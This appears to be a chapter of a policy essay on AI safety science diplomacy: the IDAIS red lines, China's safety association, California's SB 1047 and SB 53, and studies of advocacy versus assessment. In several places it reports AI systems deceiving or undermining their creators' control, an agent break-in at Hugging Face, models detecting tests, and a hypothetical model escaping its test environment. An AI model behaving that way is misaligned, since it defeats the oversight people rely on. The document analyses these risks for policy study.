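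The Chinese and Western scientists in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) first met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, and issued their statement the day before the Bletchley summit opened. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists nineteen signatories. They said that AI might pose an existential risk and asked governments to set up an international process to coordinate work on the most advanced systems, according to CHAI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*.

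At the second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, the scientists were much more specific. Geoffrey Hinton signed this time, as did Xue Lan, Fu Ying (a former vice-minister of foreign affairs), the chief executive of the Chinese developer Zhipu, and the head of research at ByteDance, which owns TikTok. The signatories cited the cooperation that had helped avert nuclear war and proposed five IDAIS red lines. The table's last column gives the main difficulty an inspector would face in applying each one.

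| Red line | What it would forbid | Difficulty for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | A system that can copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help | Developers already use AI to build AI, so much depends on what counts as approval |
| Power seeking | Actions that "unduly" increase a system's power and influence | The statement does not define "unduly" |
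| Weapons | A system that substantially helps people design weapons of mass destruction | Textbooks help too, so somebody has to measure the extra help |
| Cyberattacks | A system that can carry out seriously damaging attacks on its own | Testers have to judge from exercises what it could do to real targets |
| Deception | A system that can consistently mislead its designers or regulators about the other four dangers | A system with this ability might pass the test for it |

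The signatories also wanted governments to register large models and training runs. A country whose rules failed an international audit would lose access to world markets. Developers would have to show that their systems could not cross the lines. They and government funders would spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. This was open issue advocacy, and the Chinese signatories endorsed all of it.

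The next day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads, including the AI entrepreneur Kai-Fu Lee, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. The organisers said the officials "expressed enthusiasm" but did not name them, and this enthusiasm did not commit the officials to anything.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), issued in Venice that September, kept the Beijing red lines and added early-warning thresholds, levels of ability at which a system would be close to crossing a red line. Above a threshold, developers would need a "safety case", a quantitative argument strong enough to convince other scientists that the system was safe. The signatories also called for emergency plans and for research into ways for states to check one another's claims, and asked governments to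 keep safety research apart from their strategic rivalry. They may have taken the phrase "global public good" from China, since Xue had led the drafting of a Chinese report that used it, published two months earlier.

The Shanghai meeting of July 2025 focused on deception. The signatories said that some AI systems were already able and inclined to undermine their creators' efforts to control them. They now asked for verifiable red lines and an international body to coordinate standards. Two signatories worked for CAICT, which linked the dialogue more closely to the ministry that promotes China's AI industry. Afterwards, the scientists again met senior officials and company executives.

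By the fifth meeting, in London in 2026, the most urgent subject had become the misuse of AI. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) reports that the signatories expected that within a year people with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack abilities of states. They asked governments to cooperate against such attacks and against the misuse of biology, and mentioned loss of control mainly as a later challenge. Anthropic's disclosures about Mythos in April are one likely reason for the change. Misuse is also easier for rival governments to discuss, because a pact against criminals and terrorists does not require either side to restrain its own companies.

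Zhipu's plans show how much the first red line depends on its wording. By November 2026 the company wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). Its chief executive had signed the Beijing statement. If people approve the self-training and help with it, the model will stay within the red line, but no institution exists to decide whether their approval and help are sufficient.

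### Yao, Zhang, Xue and Zeng

The fourth prominent Chinese scientist in these dialogues is Zeng Yi, who works on brain-inspired AI at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The table shows which joint statements each of the four signed.

| | Main posts | Ditchley | Beijing | Venice | Shanghai | London |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew Yao | Dean of Tsinghua's College of AI and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
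| Zhang Ya-Qin | Dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Xue Lan | Adviser to China's cabinet; head of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance | Not listed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named in Tsinghua's announcement |
| Zeng Yi | Member of the national AI governance committee; director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Not named in Tsinghua's announcement |

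Readers cannot infer a scientist's opinion from a missing signature. Zhang, for instance, took part in the Venice meeting but is not on the list of signatories. He may have had no time to approve the text, or he may have disagreed with a sentence in it.

Yao has been the bluntest. At the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai, he compared advanced AI to a new species far more powerful than people and said that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". He said this to a Chinese audience, so it is hard to argue that he warns foreigners merely to slow them down. That year Xi Jinping also sent him a public letter praising his scientific work. The letter did not endorse his warnings, but they evidently had not lost him the leadership's favour.

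Zeng and Zhang both signed the 2023 extinction statement, and Zeng also backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. He has warned the UN Security Council about extinction and served on the advisory body that proposed the UN scientific panel. Yao and Xue joined Western scientists in a 2024 article in *Science* that warned of "an irreversible loss of human control". None of the four could have signed "Pacing the Frontier", because it came from employees of leading AI companies. Unlike the Statement on Superintelligence, the Beijing and Venice statements do not call for a general ban.

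Like Bengio, the four work on assessments as well as appeals. Bengio and colleagues list Yao, Zhang and Zeng as contributors to the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), which followed a scientific exchange on AI safety that May, lists Yao, Zhang and Xue as members of the steering committee. All the committee's members took part as individuals.

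Their fears are a minority position in Chinese AI policy, which focuses on growth, and other Chinese researchers have welcomed the idea of superintelligence. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by logogram, describes a paper from about 2015 whose author hoped that a "super brain" would be less narrow-minded than humanity.

### The Chinese association and Concordia AI

After Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit, several Chinese experts wanted one too. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Max Tegmark raised the idea and Chinese panellists responded warmly. A month later the Party's Central Committee called for a system to supervise AI safety. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then competed to become the national institute, and websites appeared in its name. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) was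 launched at the Paris summit in February 2025. It ended the competition by joining the main contenders in a network, so the government did not have to choose a winner.

The association's members include Tsinghua, CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Its address and telephone number are at Tsinghua. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leaders, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but its leadership was still unclear in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, written just before the launch. In mid-2025 it seemed to have no staff or budget of its own and only an English-language website, whereas Britain's institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 staff. Fu Ying said the Chinese government supported the association, but nobody has explained which department is responsible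 for it.

AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* calls the association "more of an engagement platform than a supervision system". Some of its members test models, but the association cannot make a Chinese company change one. Singer and his co-authors think the government backed it mainly to be included in international discussions.

They also notice that "safety" comes before "development" in the English name but after it in the Chinese one, and suggest that the association emphasises safety to foreigners and growth at home. This may read too much into the order, since Tsinghua University's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), an English account of the Paris launch, puts development first.

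Concordia AI, an organisation in Beijing, connects Chinese and foreign safety researchers less officially. It convenes discussions in China and publishes reports in English on Chinese safety research. One of its staff, Kwan Yee Ng, helped write the 2025 International AI Safety Report. Its founder, Brian Tse, signed the Shanghai statement and sits on the Singapore steering committee. Concordia mostly tells each side what the other is doing, a role similar to the "switchboard" that Emanuel Adler saw in Pugwash. This is closer to an honest broker's work, though Tse acted as an advocate when he signed a call for red lines.

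The two Chinese members of the UN scientific panel have different backgrounds from the scientists in the dialogues. Wang Jian founded Alibaba's cloud computing business and directs the research institute ZJ Lab. Song Haitao heads the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Institute and works on applying AI in industry. Neither signed any of the first four IDAIS statements. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) says that they brought the panel a perspective from poorer countries, and highlights passages in the panel's report on open models from China. But all forty members signed that report, so readers cannot tell what Wang and Song contributed.

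### Have their arguments entered official texts?

The association's first public document, its Paris initiative, borrowed heavily from the dialogues. In Beijing the scientists had said that governments needed ways to "stem distribution and operation of dangerous models". The Chinese version of the initiative calls for the means to curb the distribution and operation (分发和运营) of dangerous models. The English version also calls for scientific consensus on red lines and for early-warning thresholds, which both appear in the Venice statement. Some of the same people signed the statements and set up the association, which probably explains the overlap.

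However, the Chinese text is weaker on thresholds, saying only that scientists and governments should give early warning (预警) of systems that might cause catastrophe. Governments can issue a warning whenever they like, but to set a threshold they have to say in advance what would count as too dangerous.

Official documents also began to include similar concerns, though the link to the scientists is less certain. In September 2024 the national standards committee for cybersecurity published the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which listed the possibility of AI copying itself, seeking power and trying to take control from people. The scientists had put self-replication and power seeking on their list six months earlier, but both ideas were already common in Western research, so the committee could have found them there.

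In April 2025 the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. Its official summary cited unprecedented risks and called for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the association's scientists may have influenced this. The same measures appear in the chair's statement from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (2026), which adds that AI must always remain under human control, as Xue's committee had written in 2021. In 2026 Xi called for measures to "forestall loss of control", according to a July 2026 edition of the memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI campaigns for international limits on AI and collected these quotations to show that China might agree to such limits, so the quotations are not a balanced sample.

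The Party already used monitoring and emergency systems for epidemics and cyberattacks, and could have extended them to AI without any scientist's advice. Chinese officials also called for "secure and controllable" technology long before most of them had heard of AI alignment. The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) calls for "controllability", but not necessarily in Yao's sense.

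The most striking warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's journal of theory, which said that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals that conflicted with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. Yao and his colleagues had made the same argument for years. But *Qiushi* did not call for a slowdown, and some readers saw the passage as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. It also appeared seven weeks after more than twenty mostly Western scientists had published a paper on intelligence explosions, and may have been a response to it.

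The scientists' more demanding proposals have had less success. Officials have accepted the scientists' description of the danger more readily than their proposed restrictions, and no Chinese law is known to include the five red lines, international audits or the spending target of one third.

### Carrying the government's message

Ideas also move from the state to scientists' organisations. In April 2026 sixteen Chinese organisations issued a joint initiative on governing AI, according to Digital Watch's *China science groups release global AI governance initiative*. The China Association for Science and Technology said the initiative was meant to help build a global academic consensus. According to the same news release, reported by China Daily, China had consistently advocated balancing development with security, which is the government's standard formula. It would be a mistake to read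 the initiative as an independent scientific judgement.

The association's Paris initiative also mixes the scientists' concerns with those of the state. Besides red lines, it proposes the UN as the central forum for governing AI and asks leading countries to help poorer ones build their own capacity. Chinese diplomats say much the same. When a journalist asked about the American warnings in September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called for safeguards against AI "getting out of control" and for the UN to take the main role, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026). The proposal to help poorer countries also suits an audience of governments. In the consultations before the UN's Geneva dialogue, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most others put safety first, according to Brookings.

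Fu Ying's article announcing the association shows how hard it can be to separate expertise from national interest. She asked the major powers to cooperate on catastrophic risks despite their rivalry. She then disputed Bengio's warnings about open models, which anyone can download and modify, arguing that openness makes faults easier to find. Many computer scientists agree with her, but Chinese companies are also among the leading developers of open models.

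None of these examples shows an official telling a scientist what to say. Scientists may sincerely support the UN or open models, and an expert who wants Beijing to accept a red line has good reason to present it alongside policies the government already likes.

### Scientists and the US–China talks

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). By then Dario Amodei of Anthropic had proposed pacing the most advanced AI worldwide, with China's cooperation. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research group Omdia, said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies (quoted in The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026)). During Xi's state visit to Washington at the end of the month, the two governments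 nevertheless agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue about AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). The Venice statement had proposed incident reporting and contingency plans two years earlier. But the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents gave the governments a more immediate reason to want a channel, and neither government is known to have credited the scientists.

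On 19 November Trump and Xi met again, at a summit in Shenzhen. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said that people should stay involved in military decisions. China's official record of the meeting is short and adds little. The guardrails may include something like a red line, but neither leader has said what they are. There is no known public account of the November round of the dialogue itself.

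Officials have conducted the talks so far, but may soon need scientists. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. He thought the channel would need technical staff, perhaps from existing safety institutions. In mid-November neither government had said who would run it, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

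The Chinese association was set up for this kind of contact, and several of its members know how to test models. But the United States has placed one of them, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the foreign organisations on it. Members of Congress have also proposed limits on joint AI research with China.

### More access, less trust abroad?

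Chinese scientists appear to have better access to their own government than most Western campaigners have to theirs. Most people who sign a Western open letter never meet a minister, whereas in both Beijing and Shanghai the Chinese scientists could present a new statement to senior officials as soon as they had finished it. Xue advises the cabinet, and the government has supported an association built around people who fear catastrophe.

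But a comparison that counts only meetings makes the Chinese scientists' position look stronger than it is. When Western governments ignore a warning, scientists can appeal to voters, journalists and opposition parties. In China, an adviser whose leaders reject his proposal can only try again in private. He also depends on officials to keep inviting him, which gives him a reason to ask for what they might accept. Hinton and Bengio have excellent access too, but unlike the Chinese scientists, they have other ways to press their case.

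The problem abroad is clearest in Washington, where an official who hears a Tsinghua professor ask for limits on AI cannot be sure whether the professor is speaking as a scientist or for Beijing. Yet the Entity List and the proposed limits on research target Chinese technology more broadly, so they don't show that officials distrust these scientists. Elsewhere the problem seems smaller. Britain invited China to Bletchley despite objections at home, Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy on testing models, and Yao, Zhang and Zeng still contribute to Bengio's international report.

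How much their ties matter also depends on what a foreign government wants from them. The government can check a test result no matter who produced it, but it has to take an expert's word for what Beijing might accept, and only someone close to the leadership would know. These scientists are therefore worth talking to because of their connections, as the Soviet delegates at Pugwash were, even though the same connections cast doubt on their neutrality. They would be poor judges of whether China was keeping an agreement, so the Venice statement's call for independent methods of verification matters more than any assurance they could give.

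## Dividing the work between assessment bodies and advocacy groups

Chinese scientists who want a red line have to work through the state, but Western scientists can leave the campaigning to separate organisations. Under this division of labour, some bodies only assess the evidence and others only campaign with it. Its supporters expect it to prevent the trouble that Yoshua Bengio's two roles have caused. A hostile government has less reason to dismiss findings from people who never campaign, and campaigners can be blunt without discrediting an assessment.

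The campaign against nuclear tests had a similar division of work, though nobody had planned it. Linus Pauling roused the public, while the Pugwash conferences carried ideas between governments.

### Who assesses AI and who campaigns

Few of the organisations that deal with the dangers of AI fit entirely on one side.

| Organisation | Work on evidence | Campaigning |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Tests models for dangerous abilities; helps run the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report | None, but it is part of a government with policies of its own |
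| METR | Measures how long a task AI agents can complete | Little, though in 2023 it urged developers to adopt written plans for halting work if the risks grew too high |
| ControlAI | Briefs legislators on other people's research | Lobbies for binding rules and against superintelligence, especially in the British parliament |
| PauseAI | Little | Organises volunteers and legal protests for a pause |
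| Future of Life Institute | Funds research; publishes an index in which experts grade developers' safety practices | Published the 2023 pause letter and the 2025 call to ban superintelligence |
| Center for AI Safety | Does technical research and builds tests for AI models | Published the extinction statement; has a sister organisation that lobbies for laws |

The last two do both assessment and advocacy. The Future of Life Institute's grades may be fair, since outside experts award them, but a developer with a bad grade can point out that the institute wants to ban what the developer is trying to build.

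Even a strict division would leave Pielke's role of honest broker unfilled. Most assessors act as arbiters, and campaigners have already chosen a policy. A minister who accepts that there is a danger but has not decided how to respond also needs somebody to set out the alternatives. Think tanks do some of this work, as the Institute for Progress did after the company employees' letter of July 2026.

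### Bommasani's three stages

Rishi Bommasani divides the assessors' work further into three stages. First, researchers, companies and journalists produce evidence. Second, somebody synthesises it. Third, scientists form a consensus, which he defines as general agreement among the experts in a field, based on rigorous evidence accumulated over time.

Many people work on the first stage, but gaps remain. NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, received more than 25,000 papers in 2025, yet there was very little public evidence about what people use the main models for. Bengio's report carries out the second stage. Bommasani found "a complete void" in the third.

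Training-compute thresholds illustrate the difference between the last two stages. Some researchers think a threshold such as 10²⁶ operations is a sensible way to decide which models a law covers. Some consider compute a poor guide to risk, and others would use it only with other measures. A synthesis reports these positions, while a consensus process would bring the researchers together to find out why they disagree and whether they could accept some combination. The EU's AI Act creates a similar need for consensus because it requires developers of the riskiest models to test them with "state of the art" methods, and scientists have not agreed which methods those are.

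Bommasani wanted NeurIPS to try a standing working group, a special track for papers, and public debates with surveys of the participants before and after.

He wrote this before the UN formed its scientific panel. In a footnote he declined to discuss the panel, because its function was unclear and Donald Trump's remarks at the UN in September 2025 might have jeopardized it. The panel has survived, but it has only forty members, while more than 16,000 people attended NeurIPS in person in 2024.

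AI research also seems to lack a group of scientists who could speak for it. In *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy*, Asatani, Iwata and colleagues (2025) traced 230,737 papers that intergovernmental organisations cited between 2015 and 2023. In climate modelling, 258 scientists, or 0.62 per cent of those cited, accounted for 30 per cent of the cited work, and 97 of them had written for the IPCC. In data science and AI, 3.5 per cent of the cited scientists accounted for the same share, and the most cited did not form a connected group of co-authors. Much of this evidence predates the current AI boom. If this pattern still holds, a consensus on AI will be harder to organise than one in climate science, but also harder for a small group to control.

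Forming a consensus is also the stage at which assessors come closest to advocacy. Bommasani would confine it to questions that depend on expertise, such as which tests to trust, and leave out whether to regulate AI at all. But even a technical threshold decides which companies a law applies to, and researchers at those companies would know which side of it their employer fell on. He admits that NeurIPS relies heavily on the industry's money, and thinks that rules on conflicts of interest could deal with this. He also acknowledges the criticism that the IPCC's search for agreement favours likely outcomes over extreme ones. That criticism is relevant to AI, where experts disagree most about extreme risks.

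Until somebody runs such a process, officials who want to know what AI scientists think will be tempted to count signatures.

### California's two bills

California is the closest comparison for how campaigning and assessment might work in sequence, though it is only one American state. Its legislature can pass a bill by majority vote, whereas a government can refuse to join a treaty it dislikes. But California is home to 32 of the 50 leading AI companies, by its governor's count, so its laws matter abroad.

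In February 2024 Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported. According to Bustamante's chronology, the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1. In August Wiener took industry advice and removed a proposed regulator and the penalty for perjury, and the Assembly then passed the bill by 48 votes to 16. Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell called it "remarkably light-touch", according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Condemns Governor Newsom's Veto of Critical AI Regulation Bill* (2024). The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm was among the groups that worked for the bill.

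Prominent scientists also campaigned against California's SB 1047. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* mentions Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist. Li had written that the bill would harm American innovation. According to Fortune (2024), she also ran an AI start-up that had raised $230 million. Governor Gavin Newsom could cite a famous scientist in support of either signing or vetoing the bill.

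Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill singled out models by cost and size, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to a large model's most basic uses. He wrote that any Californian law "must be based on empirical evidence and science". Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) reports that when he announced the veto, he also said that Li and other experts would help the state develop a "science-based trajectory analysis" of the most advanced models.

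A shortage of evidence was probably not Newsom's only reason for rejecting SB 1047. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* says that SB 1047 had alarmed politicians such as Nancy Pelosi, who did not want to offend the technology companies. Asking for more science let Newsom reject the bill without appearing indifferent to safety. Stephen Casper and his co-authors warn about this kind of delay. But Newsom had also promised to consult the experts, which made it awkward to ignore their report.

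Li led the working group with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) published the group's conclusions that June in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They stated that they did not argue for or against any particular bill, but their eight principles favoured public disclosure by developers, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and a system for reporting accidents. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) lists what the group wanted developers to disclose, including how they obtain training data and what they test before a release.

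Bommasani and colleagues advocated transparency and left politicians to draft the law. They described their principles as a package, which narrows the choice. An honest broker would have compared these measures with alternatives such as licensing and described the likely results of each.

The working group took its account of AI's abilities and risks largely from the International AI Safety Report, and quoted the report's passage on the evidence dilemma in full. Bengio's report therefore has at least an indirect connection to a law, though a loose one, because the working group used it for facts and had to find the policies elsewhere.

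Wiener had introduced a new bill, SB 53, in February 2025, saying that he was "closely monitoring" the group's work, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*. At first the bill dealt mainly with whistleblowers and public computing. In July, weeks after the final report, he added a requirement that large developers disclose their safety plans. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto.

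The law requires large developers to publish a framework for managing risks, sets up a channel for reporting serious incidents to the state's emergency office, protects whistleblowers and provides for fines, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The governor's office says the law "builds on recommendations" from the group, and a law firm's summary, Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), says it adopts key elements of them.

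The July amendment is the best evidence that the experts changed the text. The praise from politicians is weaker evidence because Newsom had commissioned the group and wanted to show that it had been worth the wait, while Wiener needed the governor's signature.

SB 53 demands much less of developers than its predecessor, and Wilson Sonsini (2025), another law firm, calls it a "pared-back successor". Newsom might have signed a disclosure law in 2024 if the legislature had sent him one, so the use of neutral experts rather than campaigners is not enough to explain why SB 53 succeeded.

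AI had also changed in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists, and that Anthropic had added safeguards to a new model because it could not rule out that they were needed. They also cite evidence that models can often detect when they are being tested. Fisher Phillips' *California Unveils Landmark AI Policy Blueprint* adds that the public was paying more attention, that industry leaders increasingly expected to have to disclose safety information, and that Congress was debating limits on state laws but had not passed its own. Newsom signed SB 53 despite opposition from some of the largest companies, which spent millions on a last-minute campaign against it, according to Industry Insider.

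The campaign for SB 1047 also helped to create the working group, since Newsom would have had less reason to promise a scientific analysis without a bill to veto. The Office of Senator Scott Wiener argued that the debate had forced the major companies to be specific about their precautions. Most likely, the campaigners got politicians to take up the subject, and the experts then helped produce a bill that the governor would sign.

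That is roughly what supporters of the division hope for, but the people involved had done both assessment and advocacy. Li had campaigned against the first bill, while Bengio and Lawrence Lessig, who both reviewed the group's draft, had campaigned for it. Politicians may have trusted the group because it had heard from both supporters and opponents of the bill, rather than because its members were neutral.

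### Who cites evidence to US regulators

Campaigners also supply evidence themselves. Before a US federal agency adopts a rule, it must usually publish a proposal and consider comments from anyone who sends them. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in such comments. They chose 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. A docket is the file an agency opens for a proposed rule or a request for information. After dropping mass mailings and anything under two pages, they had 2,664 of the original 13,698 comments.

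The team then used a language model to extract the citations. About four in five of its extractions were correct when checked against documents the team had annotated by hand. The team classified each commenter and source, and compared commenters while allowing for comment length, organisation and docket. A business comment of typical length had about four citations.

| Commenter | Citations, relative to a business comment of the same length | Sources that stand out |
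|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 0.6 | None; they cited less of everything |
| Businesses | 1 | Websites |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | Laws and government documents |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | Research articles and government documents |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | None; they cited more of everything |
| Universities | 2.4 | Research articles, about eight times as many as businesses |

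No type of commenter clearly cited itself the most, although Tran and her colleagues had expected businesses to, as food companies had in an earlier study of public health. Just over half of the 779 commenters in this part of the analysis cited their own organisation at least once, but 38 of them produced 55 per cent of all such citations. These 38 were 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, 9 universities and 6 trade bodies. An organisation that produces research and then cites it to a regulator is doing both assessment and advocacy, and companies are evidently not the only ones that do this.

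Using Pielke's roles, Tran and colleagues compare universities to science arbiters, class businesses as issue advocates, and call civil society groups honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of sources. The figures can't support these labels because, as the team acknowledges, the data do not record which policies a comment endorses. A group campaigning for a ban could cite fifty varied sources that all favour it, and an honest broker could compare five options without citing any. The team also writes that civil society commenters seem to draw on "whatever sources support their position", which describes an advocate.

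Citation counts show how much a commenter documents its claims and whose research it relies on, but identifying brokers would require reading the comments and recording how many options each one describes and whether it acknowledges the drawbacks of the option it supports. The study also does not show whether the citations influenced any regulator, since many of the dockets have not yet led to a rule.

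### Can extreme groups help moderate ones?

The division of labour assumes that campaigners will at least not harm the assessors. Some activists think campaigners help them. A PauseAI volunteer, replying to a post by the forum user Buck, claimed that a *radical flank*, a group with more extreme aims or methods than the rest of its movement, prepares an audience for moderate persuasion. Such a group might make moderates look reasonable by contrast, but it might also make the whole movement look extreme.

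Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, tested both possibilities in two experiments with 2,772 participants. In the second, participants first read about an invented climate group, Climate Action Today. In some versions it wanted to phase out fossil fuels for cars and heating over fifteen years, and in others it wanted to end all fossil fuel use within one year. The researchers separately varied whether the group marched peacefully or damaged companies' property and threw stones at their employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second group, which lobbied governments, ran petitions and demonstrated peacefully.

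Support for this moderate group averaged 73 on a 100-point scale when the first group was violent and 69 when it was peaceful. The first experiment, about animal rights, produced a similar small gain. The radical group lost support, but participants did not turn against the movement's wider goals. Extreme aims made no clear difference to support for the moderates in either experiment.

That last result is relevant to scientists who call for a ban on superintelligence, because they have a far-reaching aim but use ordinary methods, such as signing statements and talking to journalists. The experiments give no reason to expect that their call will make licensing look moderate. It might do so in a negotiation, where a large demand can make a smaller one easier to accept, but the experiments measured public support, not bargaining.

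The size of the effect also depends on circumstances. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024) ran two further experiments, with 485 and 455 participants. In the first, about sustainable food at a British university, moderate protesters gained support when a violent group acted alongside them. In the second, about fracking in the United States, the main effect was that the violent group lost support. The studies of real events that they review have mixed results. One found that violent civil rights protests moved white voters towards the Republicans, and another found that Green parties received fewer votes near places where environmentalists had committed sabotage.

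Simpson and colleagues also made the contrast between the two groups easy to see, because participants read about both within minutes. They warn that the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents persuaded the public that the two groups were one. This is a serious risk for AI safety. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat attributed to an activist, reportedly a senior member of Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Readers who see only a headline about AI safety activists may not distinguish Stop AI from PauseAI, or either group from evaluators such as METR, which also say they work on AI safety.

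### How the division breaks down

The field is small, so assessors and campaigners often share donors, colleagues or former employers. PauseAI appealed for support in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many evaluators and grant-makers also write. One reader asked how PauseAI would tell its volunteers that it had money only until October. A foundation that rescued PauseAI might well fund evaluators too. Shared funding would not make the evaluators biased, but an opponent could cite it against them without finding a biased result. Separate donors would be the obvious remedy, if enough were willing to pay.

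Shared staff cause a different problem among the assessors. At least four people, including Bommasani and the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song, worked on both the Californian report and Bengio's 2025 edition, and the Californian report relied on Bengio's. A minister therefore learns less from their agreement than from agreement between two independent reports.

Assessors also cannot control how others use their findings. A campaigner can accurately quote the International AI Safety Report on how severe a loss of control might be, and an opponent can accurately quote it on how uncertain the likelihood is. Politicians also choose which findings to act on. The governor's office presented SB 53 as a response to the Californian group's recommendations, even though the law does not require evaluation by outsiders, which the group had named as a key instrument.

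Assessors can correct such uses in public, as Myles Allen did with the climate protesters' twelve-year slogan. His correction did not require him to take a side on the protest. To keep their reputation for neutrality, assessors would have to correct the companies' exaggerations as readily as the campaigners'.

Opponents have little reason to respect the division. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the commerce secretary complained that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for regulation. The institute tested models and wrote guidance, and had no regulatory power. But the administration kept it and its testing work, perhaps because officials wanted to know what the models could do. If so, the institute was protected more by being useful than by staying out of campaigns.

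A strict division can also silence the people who know most. Suppose an evaluator testing an unreleased model discovers that it can escape its test environment. Campaigners have no access to the model, so they cannot raise the alarm for her, and a technical paper might not appear until after the release. Roussos's distinction between drawing attention to a problem and advocating a policy suggests a less rigid rule. The evaluator could tell ministers plainly that the model is dangerous and how sure she is, and leave others to argue for a ban, a licence or a delay. Her contract would have to allow this, because evaluators often depend on the developer for access and may have promised to keep what they see confidential.
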